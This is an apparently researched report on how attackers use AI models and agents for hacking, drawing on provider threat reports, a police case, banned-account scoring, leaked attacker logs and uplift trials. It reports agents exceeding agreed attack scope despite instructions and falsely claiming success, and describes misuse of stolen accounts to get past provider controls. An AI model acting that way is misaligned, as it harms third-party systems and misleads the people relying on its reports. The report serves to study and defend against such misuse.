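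The case is more informative about speed, because it is one of the few public cases with figures from before and after the attacker adopted AI tools. The thefts began in September 2025, and the ringleader at first searched for weak websites with an ordinary scanning tool. At the end of August 2026 the ringleader started using a coding agent and an automated system for testing networks. 何 reports that 60 companies were hacked in the next 44 days, or about 40 a month. That leaves roughly 30 organisations for the year before, or two or three a month, so the ringleader became about 16 times as fast. We can't separate the agent's contribution from that of the testing system, and the later victims may have been easier targets. Seoul police said an attack on this scale would once have needed a whole hacking group.

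### Politically motivated hackers

In the spring of 2026, one French speaker used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with the companies that supply their software. Anthropic hasn't published the person's name but tracks them as GTG-50029 and calls them a hacktivist, a hacker with a political cause. The targets suggest a political motive, as does a searchable site the attacker built, where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

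The attacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Others yielded details of party donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some from minors. Claude helped find and exploit a previously undocumented flaw in widely used website software, and agents examined many targets in parallel. The attacker chose whom to expose, combined the stolen records with tens of millions of rows from older leaks and published the results.

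Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers. The claim that this person was low-level needs more support, because the company doesn't describe anything they did before using AI. It does show that one person ran an operation that would normally take a team.

The attacker ran the campaign for a month using stolen keys. Anthropic says it disrupted the operation, but closing an account is a weak remedy when the account belongs to someone else, and it can't take back what the attacker has already published.

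### Old playbooks

OpenAI's report of October 2025 is much less alarming. The company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including some that ran scams or spread propaganda, and it concluded that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Three of the report's new cases involved hacking.

| Language of the accounts | Who OpenAI thought they were, and why | What they used ChatGPT for |
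|---|---|---|
| Russian | Affiliates of criminal groups; they posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for those groups | Writing and correcting parts of programs that steal passwords or control other people's computers |
| Korean | Possibly North Korean; their activity overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI didn't think this was enough for an attribution | Phishing drafts, often about cryptocurrency; code for malicious software |
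| Chinese | Operators serving Chinese intelligence needs; in at least one case, the email address behind an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages | Phishing in Chinese, English and Japanese; correcting and modifying existing tools |

All three already knew something about attacking computers. OpenAI judged the Chinese-language operators competent but unsophisticated. They polished the tone of their phishing emails but left implausible contact details in the signatures. In each case, people used the model's answers and did the rest of the work themselves. OpenAI found no sign that ChatGPT had given them abilities they couldn't have got from public sources. It disabled the accounts. It acknowledged that it couldn't verify what the Russian-language operators did outside ChatGPT, so it doesn't name any victims in their case.

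Google seemed to disagree a month later, when the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) said that attackers had moved beyond using AI for productivity gains and were using malicious software that calls on AI while it runs. The next edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, again emphasised productivity gains, in researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

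OpenAI and Anthropic disagree mostly because they measured different things. OpenAI asked whether its models let attackers do something they couldn't otherwise have done. Anthropic also counts an increase in speed, scale or depth as uplift, but it too found that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers used stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws. Even old techniques create a new problem for defenders when attackers can quickly try them on far more targets.

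The products also differed. OpenAI's three groups asked for code and text, while in Anthropic's most striking cases, agents carried out the attacks. OpenAI's conclusion was probably right about the accounts it examined in 2025, but it should not be applied to the agents of 2026.

### What case reports leave out

Anthropic picked its 2026 cases because they were notable, so we can't use them to estimate what share of attackers are spies. The 832 banned accounts in its June 2026 analysis are a better sample for that kind of estimate.

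OpenAI's choice of cases varies even more. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), its threat report for June, covers two propaganda campaigns from China and no cyberattacks. One campaign blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and the other criticised American tariffs and technology policy. Hardly anyone engaged with either. Hackers surely kept using ChatGPT that spring, but OpenAI chose to write about a subject in which it has a commercial interest, since it needs the data centres.

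Providers have mixed incentives when they write about hacking too. A company looks vigilant when it describes the attackers it caught, and an alarming account of what its model did also advertises the model. But the company has reasons to play down the harm, especially if customers or regulators might blame it. Outsiders can rarely check these accounts, because the conversations are private and the victims are mostly anonymous. Even the provider is unsure how many victims there were, because it sees the model's work more clearly than the results, and a model may report a success that never happened, as GTG-1002 discovered.

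The largest gap is the people whom providers don't catch, or catch late. One Chinese group used Claude for nine months against telecommunications companies and government databases in Vietnam before Anthropic detected it. In other cases, someone other than the provider discovered the misuse. The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that an unidentified hacker, believed to be a Chinese speaker, had used several language models and an automated testing tool to break into South Korean financial institutions (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The same month, IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reported that another Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to breach more than 100 company websites for about $50.

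Police cases are also biased, and probably overstate the share of attackers who are young, local or clumsy. Officers in Seoul can arrest a suspect in South Korea but would have trouble reaching one in Moscow or Pyongyang, and careless people are easier to catch anywhere. Even in the Seoul case, only 15 of the roughly 90 organisations had reported damage by the time police announced the arrests, so most of the victims may not have known that anyone had broken in.

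## Does technical skill still mark out the dangerous users?

A provider can't investigate every suspected attacker equally closely, so it has to decide which ones to prioritize. Security teams have usually prioritized skilled attackers, and have judged skill partly by how many different techniques someone used. That made sense when people had to learn each technique themselves, but if a chatbot supplies the knowledge, a beginner's requests may look as alarming as an expert's.

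Anthropic's June 2026 study of accounts it had banned, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), concluded that skill had become a poor guide to risk. Two months later Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of logs from attackers' own machines, which concluded that skill "largely determines" how much an attacker gets out of AI. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic mostly scored what people got the model to work on, while Talos looked at how well the work turned out.

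### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The company found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, its investigators also get leads from intelligence partners and public sources. The team kept the 832 accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the attackers used. Anthropic therefore banned more than 832 accounts that year, so the earlier estimate of 3.4 banned accounts per million Claude users is too low.

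For each account, the team summarised the activity, picked out the techniques and matched them to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. Each observation means that somebody used Claude for a technique, such as disguising a malicious program, whether or not the technique worked on a victim.

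The team then gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part of the score | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, matches with threat intelligence, efforts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to enable the harm; a riskier way of reaching the model, with programming interfaces and coding agents scoring highest |
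| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, according to classifiers and investigators |

Claude itself graded each person's technical skill from their prompts and tools, based on how much expertise the work required, how able the person seemed and whether the tools were custom-made.

Risk formulas in cybersecurity usually multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead. Somebody who has written working malware with Claude's help but has no known victims would score zero under multiplication, but might score 55 under addition (30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact). Addition also gives a score above zero to a beginner who produces a dangerous program by accident. However, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. A high score means that somebody got worrying help from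 Claude, not necessarily that they are what most people would call a dangerous attacker.

### What the attackers wanted help with

Most of the users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to build tools, and nearly all of those were writing malicious software. About 65% wanted to disguise files or code, and 55% wanted to get past security software or disable it. Collecting data from a computer was a goal for 56%, but many of these people may not have broken into anything yet, since writing a program that steals passwords would count as collecting data.

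Far fewer accounts (54, or 6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after getting into it. Lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observations.

The techniques were mostly familiar. Verizon, the American telecommunications company, analysed 11 months of the same data with Anthropic for its annual report on data breaches. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that the median technique already had 55 known examples of malware that used it. Fewer than 2.5% of observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Claude was therefore mostly supplying knowledge that skilled attackers already had, which should narrow the gap between them and beginners.

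This may not last. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* quotes Verizon's warning that the assessment "might be obsolete" by publication. The accounts also date from before the public could use Anthropic's strongest models. Even the cyberattacks in the company's September 2026 report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

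### The rise from 33% to 56%

The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues call this the most striking result and take it as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations.

Almost all the accounts rated "medium or higher" were rated medium. Munera reports that under 1% of the 793 accounts in Verizon's version were high or critical risk, which is seven accounts at most. The change therefore comes almost entirely from accounts crossing the line between low and medium, and a small change in scores can move many accounts across a line. If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, adding six points to every score would raise the share above the line from 33% to 56%.

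An account's score could rise by six points without its owner becoming more ambitious. Coding agents score higher than the chat window, so a move to Claude Code would raise the vulnerability part of the score even if the owner's requests stayed the same. A more capable model would raise it too. Better detection gives investigators more evidence of intent and harm, which Guru and colleagues acknowledge may explain some of the increase.

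The requests themselves are better evidence of a change. Between the two halves of the year, use of Claude to find valid accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9% and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while use for building tools fell by 12% and use for phishing fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's scoring method can't explain these changes, but a change in which accounts it caught could. The changes are also modest, and the most common techniques stayed much the same all year. Attackers probably did move somewhat towards hands-on work in live networks, but the figures don't establish a 70% increase in danger. They also can't support the analysis's claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the team chose accounts for their detail and didn't count all attackers.

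### What a correlation of 0.28 means

Guru and colleagues tested whether skilled users posed more risk by comparing each account's skill grade with the rest of its score. They excluded skill from that score to avoid partly comparing skill with itself. The correlation was 0.28.

A correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. It would be 1 if the rest of the score rose in a perfectly straight line with skill, and 0 if the two had no linear relationship. Squaring the *r* of 0.28 gives about 0.08, so differences in skill statistically account for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

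An investigator might have time to examine only one of two accounts. If skill and the remaining score both follow bell curves, choosing the more skilled user would pick the account with the higher remaining score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a random choice. Skill is still somewhat informative, but it's a poor way to sort a long queue.

The number of techniques a person uses is also a weak guide to how dangerous they are, with a correlation of 0.27 between that number and the risk score. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Using 16 techniques might once have suggested a well-funded team, but it may now only suggest someone who asked a chatbot a lot of questions.

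How people used Claude was a better guide to risk than their technical skill. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted risk as well. Some of this difference comes from the scoring itself, because investigators will see more potential harm in work inside somebody else's network than in an unfinished program.

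Guru and colleagues expect even this signal to fade as more attackers use AI for live operations. They think the software that attackers build around a model to let it carry out one stage after another by itself will matter more. Their main example is the espionage campaign of November 2025, which scored the full 100 points with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. But building that software took skill, so the highest-scoring attackers in the analysis were a capable team. This counts somewhat against the idea that skill no longer matters. The argument will be stronger if beginners can get a model to build such software for them.

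### Problems with the evidence

The low correlation could partly be a measurement problem. An expert who delegates everything can look like a novice, as with the ransomware seller, and a novice whose agent chooses advanced tools can look like an expert. Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero. If half the variation in each of the skill grades and the remaining scores were error, a true correlation of 0.56 would show up as 0.28. Guru and colleagues don't report checking Claude's grades against those of human experts, so we don't know how large the errors are.

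The choice of accounts may also lower the correlation. A skilled attacker who asks a few careful questions and does the rest by hand leaves little to map, so probably won't be among the 832 accounts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), adds that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may deliberately use other companies' models. If many of the best attackers are missing, the remaining accounts differ less in skill, which makes skill seem to matter less than it does.

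About 80% of the attackers had misused Claude Code, yet people who used only the chat window had much the same risk scores as people who used only coding agents. Selection might also explain this similarity. Coding agents get extra points, so the chat users must have scored higher on other factors, unless the extra points are very few. Perhaps chat accounts left enough detail for the study only when their activity was unusually serious. An agent records every command it runs, so an ordinary attacker using one could qualify more easily.

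To check whether Claude's skill grades had distorted the ranking of accounts, Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96. This is reassuring about the ranking but is weak evidence about skill. Skill is one of four ingredients in a part of the score worth 35 points, and removing a small item from a total rarely changes the order much.

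The analysis is good evidence that Anthropic shouldn't use apparent skill to decide which accounts to investigate first. It's much weaker evidence that skilled and unskilled attackers now do equal damage, because the score doesn't measure success, and Anthropic often can't see what happened to the victims.

### Logs from the attackers' own machines

Coding tools leave records of the user's prompts on the user's computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what Talos found in such records from attackers who used Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026). Talos could therefore study misuse by customers of several companies, even if no provider had noticed it. Because the records came from careless attackers, they probably include too few cautious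 professionals. Biasini doesn't say how many logs there were, so the study is a set of cases rather than a survey.

The requests fell into three categories. Some people wanted malicious software. Others wanted to run a criminal operation on a larger scale, including one who built a chatbot to cheat people out of cryptocurrency. Many wanted to find flaws in websites and software, often for a bug bounty, a reward that a company pays for reporting a flaw. Talos couldn't always tell whether this last group had permission.

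For several of the operators, Talos assessed skill in programming separately from skill in the rest of the work.

| Operator | What the AI worked on | Skill, according to Talos | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk mailer | Building and running a system to test old email addresses | Intermediate to advanced with email; novice to intermediate at programming | Messages failed authentication throughout; Gmail began to limit them |
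| French speaker | Turning public research on a known flaw into a tool for stealing passwords and keys | Intermediate at running attacks; novice to intermediate at programming | 9,180 machines on the target list; data from 54 |
| Turkish speaker | Looking after servers; no direct link to the attack software | Intermediate at running systems; novice to intermediate at programming | Up to 582 machines mining cryptocurrency |
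| Brazilian Portuguese speaker | Testing websites, perhaps not always with permission | Junior to intermediate in security; weaker at programming | About 1.9 million password guesses in one test, none successful |

These people knew a good deal about their trade but less about writing software, and in most of the cases the AI supplied the programming skill they lacked. A single grade for "technical sophistication", such as the one in Anthropic's score, would hide this difference. The bulk mailer understood how email companies decide which senders to trust, but often just told the AI to do the work or find out what was wrong. Talos concluded that AI had greatly extended what this person could do, but also found that the AI spent much of its time fixing problems it had caused earlier.

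The bug bounty cases are a closer comparison, because people of different ability were attempting similar work. One researcher, who seemed to have a company's permission, gave the AI a precise list of what to test and what to leave alone. This produced more than 40 findings, each with evidence and a draft report. Another user asked for serious flaws of every kind at once, gave no direction and grew frustrated with the results. Biasini expects users like this to submit reports of little value and to struggle to answer a company's questions about them.

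Axios similarly reports that experienced hackers gained a lot from AI, for example by automating the search for unknown flaws, while novice attackers struggled to get beyond building attack tools.

Talos reasoned somewhat circularly. It inferred people's skill partly from the quality of their work, then attributed poor work to low skill. The French speaker's code contained duplicated sections and features that didn't work as described, but a language model may have written those parts, and an expert in a hurry might have left them in.

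### Where the two studies agree

Both found that attackers use AI heavily to build software, that people can now attempt things they couldn't have programmed themselves, and that agents are doing the hands-on work. In two long sessions with a Chinese-speaking operator, an assistant carried out more than 4,200 actions, most of them commands it had chosen itself. The operator gained access to recordings from live surveillance cameras but failed to take over the server. Talos also describes a toolkit that could run an attack unattended, from reconnaissance to persistence. Its users broke into a series of organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia. This supports Anthropic's emphasis on the systems that attackers build around a model.

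The two sources seem to disagree about beginners. Guru and colleagues saw more people of low and moderate skill using Claude for live operations, whereas the novices in Talos's logs had trouble getting past the tool-building stage. Both findings can be right if many beginners now attempt live attacks and most do them badly. An unskilled person can ask for the same dangerous thing as an expert and often get some version of it, but the expert is more likely to notice when it doesn't work and to know what to ask next.

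This fits the evidence from cybercrime forums that AI coding tools mainly help people who can already program. Talos's cases suggest that knowing a criminal trade can also help, even if the person programs badly.

Poorly executed attacks can still do harm when an agent repeats them with little effort. The French speaker got data from only 0.6% of the machines on the list, but that still meant 54 victims. The amateur who broke into 14 companies also left "a few gaping holes" in the work (Fadilpašić, 2026, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*).

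## Can a chatbot turn a novice into an attacker?

To estimate how much AI helps an attacker, researchers can run an uplift trial, in which they set two groups of people the same task, give only one group AI, and compare the results. We can't tell from case reports or chat logs what an attacker would have managed without AI, because nobody can rerun the attack without it.

### How an uplift trial works

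Suppose researchers give 100 beginners a chatbot and ask them to break into a practice network, and 30 succeed. Some of the 30 might have got in with just a search engine and free tools, so the researchers need a control group of similar people who get the same task, time and resources, except for the AI. If 28 out of 100 people in the control group succeed, the chatbot's uplift is only two percentage points. AI safety evaluations emphasise methods such as fixed benchmarks, but Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that they should focus on measuring uplift in people.

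A biology trial shows how misleading a result can be without a control group. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks in the summer of 2025. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Without the internet-only group, readers could have credited AI for the 5.2% who succeeded.

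Researchers should also assign people to the groups at random. If people choose their group, the more skilled or motivated ones may choose AI, and their skill or motivation will look like an effect of the AI. Even with random assignment, one group may have more talented people by chance. Researchers call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one at least that large, by convention less than one time in 20.

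### The RAND trial

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, commissioned RAND to run a trial of this kind for cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to leading models of the time, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants worked on three chains of tasks, each representing a complete attack on a practice system.

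On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without. For technical participants, the difference was five points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The differences in completion rates were generally not statistically significant.

AI may still have made a difference. Suppose each group had 40 novices, and 12 finished without AI and 19 with it. The gap would be about 18 percentage points, but luck matters so much in groups this small that the true uplift could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to nearly 40 points. Smaller effects are even harder to detect. A trial would need roughly 800 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, as in the earlier example of a chatbot with a billion users.

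The difficulty of the tasks also limited what RAND could measure. If many of the technical participants could finish the easiest chain without AI, it had little room to improve their results, which might explain why they gained less than the novices. On the harder chains, a chatbot could have helped people get halfway through instead of a tenth of the way without increasing the number who finished.

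AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think that AI gave people a mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. The mechanic who wants to break into his old garage's booking system would get this help on the first evening, when he might otherwise have given up. Onboarding may therefore increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than each person's chance of success.

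Schachner and Wachter (2026) saw something similar in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, which followed one beginner for almost a year. The beginner, one of the two researchers, was a computing student with about six years' experience of running computer systems but none of hacking. Using an AI system that coordinates security tools, the student solved four of five challenges from an Austrian national competition. Two of them took the student less time than the average for other contestants who answered a survey, but another took seven hours, compared with an average of 1.8. The student spent ten hours on the fifth challenge without solving it.

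Before the study, the student found hacking intimidating, mainly because it wasn't clear where to start. Afterwards, the student reported being able to do beginner-level tasks without AI, so some of the added skill may last after a person stops using the tool. This is a single case, and someone without an IT background would probably have struggled more.

RAND also measured speed. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, but these differences weren't statistically significant either. They are also hard to interpret because they leave out everyone who didn't finish. If AI enabled some slow people to finish who would otherwise have failed, those people would make the AI group look slower. (Half of the people with AI also met refusals, which cost them time.)

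A smaller study found clearer signs of uplift by counting steps instead of completed attacks. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues asked 38 novices to attempt eight kinds of task, either with code written by models from mid-2025 or with only the internet. Over 101 attempts, people with the code got an average of 0.88 steps further, with a plausible range of 0.16 to 1.71 steps. A second analysis, which compared the groups task by task, also found an advantage for people with the code, but it wasn't statistically significant.

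Among people who had worked both ways, the weaker performers gained the most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Part of this may be luck, since people who do unusually badly on one task tend to do better on the next. But RAND's larger estimate for novices fits the same pattern.

### When an agent does the work

The people in RAND's trial used the AI as a chatbot. RAND's researchers later tried the same challenges with Claude Code, running on Anthropic's publicly available Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026) that the agent solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Its instructions were simple and contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people stepped in only occasionally, when a process got stuck.

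The challenges included the hard chains that almost nobody in the trial had finished, even with eight hours and a chatbot. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anybody who can install Claude Code can now carry out such attacks. They also think it reasonable to assume that novices can exploit many systems that lack security updates, "very soon, if not now".

Both of RAND's results can be right, because the person had a different job in each. Someone advised by a chatbot still has to carry out every step, while an agent does that itself. Suppose an attack has ten steps. A novice with a chatbot who gets each step right 80% of the time will complete the whole attack only about 11% of the time, while an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it about 82% of the time. A moderate improvement at each step can therefore greatly increase the chance of completing the attack.

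The models had also improved between the two studies, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the switch from chat to agent. A student contest helps separate the two causes. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave an AI assistant to 41 of the 95 people who entered a 24-hour contest with 17 new challenges. They also ran agents on the same challenges without human help, using 12 combinations of model and software.

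The best agent scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams, at a cost of about $96. This was the best of the 12 combinations, so it slightly overstates how well the agents did overall. People with the assistant did worse, and Tang and colleagues found that the main obstacle was often the users themselves. Many novices gave the assistant too little information or kept asking for another answer until one worked. An agent that wrote its own instructions avoided this problem. Agents running on weaker models all did badly, whatever software surrounded them.

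Knowing how to use AI partly made up for not knowing about security. Students who knew little about security but had a lot of practice with AI achieved competitive scores, while some who knew more about security but had little practice with AI solved few challenges. A person who has never attacked a computer but uses coding agents every day at work may therefore gain more from these agents than we would expect of a novice.

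An amateur can also partly make up for a lack of skill by paying for an AI agent to work longer. The AI Security Institute tested seven models on simulated attacks, one of which had 32 steps, and varied how much text each model could process and produce. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a tenfold increase in that amount improved performance by up to 59% and required no particular technical sophistication from the operator.

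### What RAND's second study leaves open

The follow-up had no new human participants, so it isn't an uplift trial. The agent could do the work with simple instructions, but those came from researchers who knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise a stuck process. A real novice might choose the wrong tool, stop too early or believe a false report of success. The case of the amateur who broke into 14 companies suggests that some beginners succeed, but we don't know how many others tried and failed.

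In one case, a model also saved time and money by using progress another model had already made on the same system. RAND's figures may therefore slightly understate the time and money agents need. An intruder's agent could benefit in the same way at a real company that has only partly cleaned up after an earlier break-in.

RAND's challenges didn't test every part of an attacker's work. The mechanic would also have to find out whether the booking system has a weakness, keep the police from tracing him and find a use for whatever he took. Even so, Sperisen and colleagues have good evidence that the technical part of an attack on a weak system no longer requires an expert.

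### The Hack The Box contest

The security training company Hack The Box compared many more people in a three-day contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. Of the 1,078 teams that attempted at least one challenge, 120 used AI agents under human supervision and 958 were human-only. According to the company's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025*, about 73% of the AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

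The teams chose for themselves whether to use AI, although the company calls this the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind. A team that took the trouble to connect an agent to the contest was probably more committed than one that signed up on a whim. This difference could especially inflate the headline figure, that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times as high as the others. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of about 1.7. Much of the larger advantage therefore seems to come from teams that solved nothing, and we can't tell whether they failed for lack of AI or of interest.

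The contest also shows that uplift depends on how it is measured. AI teams solved 42.6% of the "very easy" challenges and human-only teams solved 19.1%. On the "easy" challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The ratio between the teams' rates therefore grew from about 2.2 to 3.4, while the gap shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2. Hack The Box uses ratios and concludes that AI helped most at medium difficulty. The gap is more useful for estimating how many extra attacks succeed, and it was larger on the very easy challenges than on the easy ones.

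AI helped the best teams more with speed than with the number of challenges they solved. In the top 5% of Hack The Box's results, AI teams finished challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams, but the best AI team solved 32 of the 36 challenges while the best human-only team solved them all. Lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). RAND, by contrast, estimated that novices gained more speed than technical people. Neither result is strong, since RAND's could be due to chance and Hack The Box's could reflect which teams chose to use AI.

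### What a skilled person still adds

Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and report the weaknesses. The most recent controlled study of these testers is *Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026. Yu, Zhang and colleagues matched 40 testers in 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to work with AI. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The AI was Claude Code, running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one of Anthropic's. The researchers also had the same agent attack the network alone. They scored each valid finding by its severity.

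| | People without AI (20) | People with the agent (20) | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 3 | 13 | No |
| Attacked systems outside the agreed limits | 2 | 15 | Yes |

The tester with AI beat their partner in 18 of the 20 pairs. This result is statistically significant, so it is much firmer evidence of uplift than RAND's trial provides. However, the testers already knew how to attack a network. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

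The agent alone found more weaknesses than the average person in either group, but it never got from the outer part of the network to the internal machines. It kept working on a system that gave no route to them, whereas a person could redirect it. When the agent reported that it had run out of options, one tester insisted on a broader search, and the agent then found a way into the internal network. Another tester accepted a similar assessment and stopped. A novice seems more likely to stop, because recognising that an agent has ended its search too soon takes some experience.

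People also had to check the agent's claims. Expert reviewers rejected about a quarter of the findings from testers with AI, compared with about 19% from testers without it. Some reports described failed attacks as successful or named the wrong machine.

A novice using an AI agent may also damage systems they never meant to touch. Experienced testers with AI took 505 actions against systems they had no permission to attack, compared with eight by testers without AI, although four people accounted for 87% of the 505. In some cases the agent went beyond the agreed limits by itself, despite clear instructions. A novice is unlikely to control an agent better than these testers did.

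Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that, in the spring of 2026, early users testing Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity models in real environments also found that they might still need significant expertise to use them well. Newer models may need less human help. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose builders had reviewed its security and hadn't planted any route in. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's leading models, broke in without human help in all 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

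The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). We can't compare this result directly with the DeepSeek agent's failure, because the networks were different and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But it is strong evidence that, on at least some networks of this kind, an agent no longer needs a skilled person to redirect it. The institute had switched off the model's cybersecurity safeguards, so a novice with an ordinary account shouldn't expect the same performance.

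### Practice networks have no defenders

No security team was watching Zero Energy either. The AI Security Institute acknowledged that the practice networks in its earlier tests had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alert. RAND's challenges also had no active defenders. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include them, although the tests would cost more and the results would depend on how good the defenders were.

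Defenders could reduce a novice's uplift more than an expert's. An expert can tell the agent to avoid detection, and may notice that somebody has started to investigate. A novice who doesn't know what normal activity looks like can't easily judge whether the agent's actions stand out. AI may also help the defenders, as Sperisen and colleagues point out, and a test that measures only attacks doesn't capture this.

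Many victims, however, have nobody watching or don't notice in time, as may have happened to most of the organisations in the Seoul case.

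## What does training a chatbot to refuse achieve?

Someone with an ordinary account faces the safeguards that the AI Security Institute switched off for its test of GPT-6.2 Astra. The first is often refusal, where the model declines a request because its developer trained it to. Providers also run classifiers, which are separate from the model and can block its answers.

### How a model learns to refuse

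A new language model has only learned to continue text, and it will continue a request for malicious software as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers change this by training the model further on examples of good answers, including refusals. They then score its answers to many more requests, and the model gradually shifts towards the kinds of answer that score well.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI produces its training examples. Staff write a policy for each type of harm. A model gets a request with the relevant policy, reasons about which rules apply and writes an answer. A second model throws out answers that break the policy. OpenAI then trains a new model on the remaining answers but removes the policy from the requests, so the new model has to learn the rules instead of looking them up.

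Before GPT-5, OpenAI trained ChatGPT's models to either answer in full or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. This worked well against people who said they wanted to cause harm, but it made the result depend heavily on wording. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one.

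### Answering the harmless part

OpenAI trained GPT-5 to use what it calls safe completions, which give the harmless part of an answer and leave out the rest. The model can answer in full, give general guidance without the details that would make it usable for harm, or refuse with a short explanation and a suggestion of something else. The scoring changed as well:

**reward = helpfulness × safety**

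Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose somebody asks how criminals break into online shops. Detailed instructions might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so the reward is 0. A flat refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.1. An outline of the common methods, with advice on blocking them, might score 0.7 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, so the reward is 0.7. The model therefore learns to give the outline. But if the user says they plan to rob a particular shop, OpenAI's policy is to refuse even general information that the model would give to anyone else.

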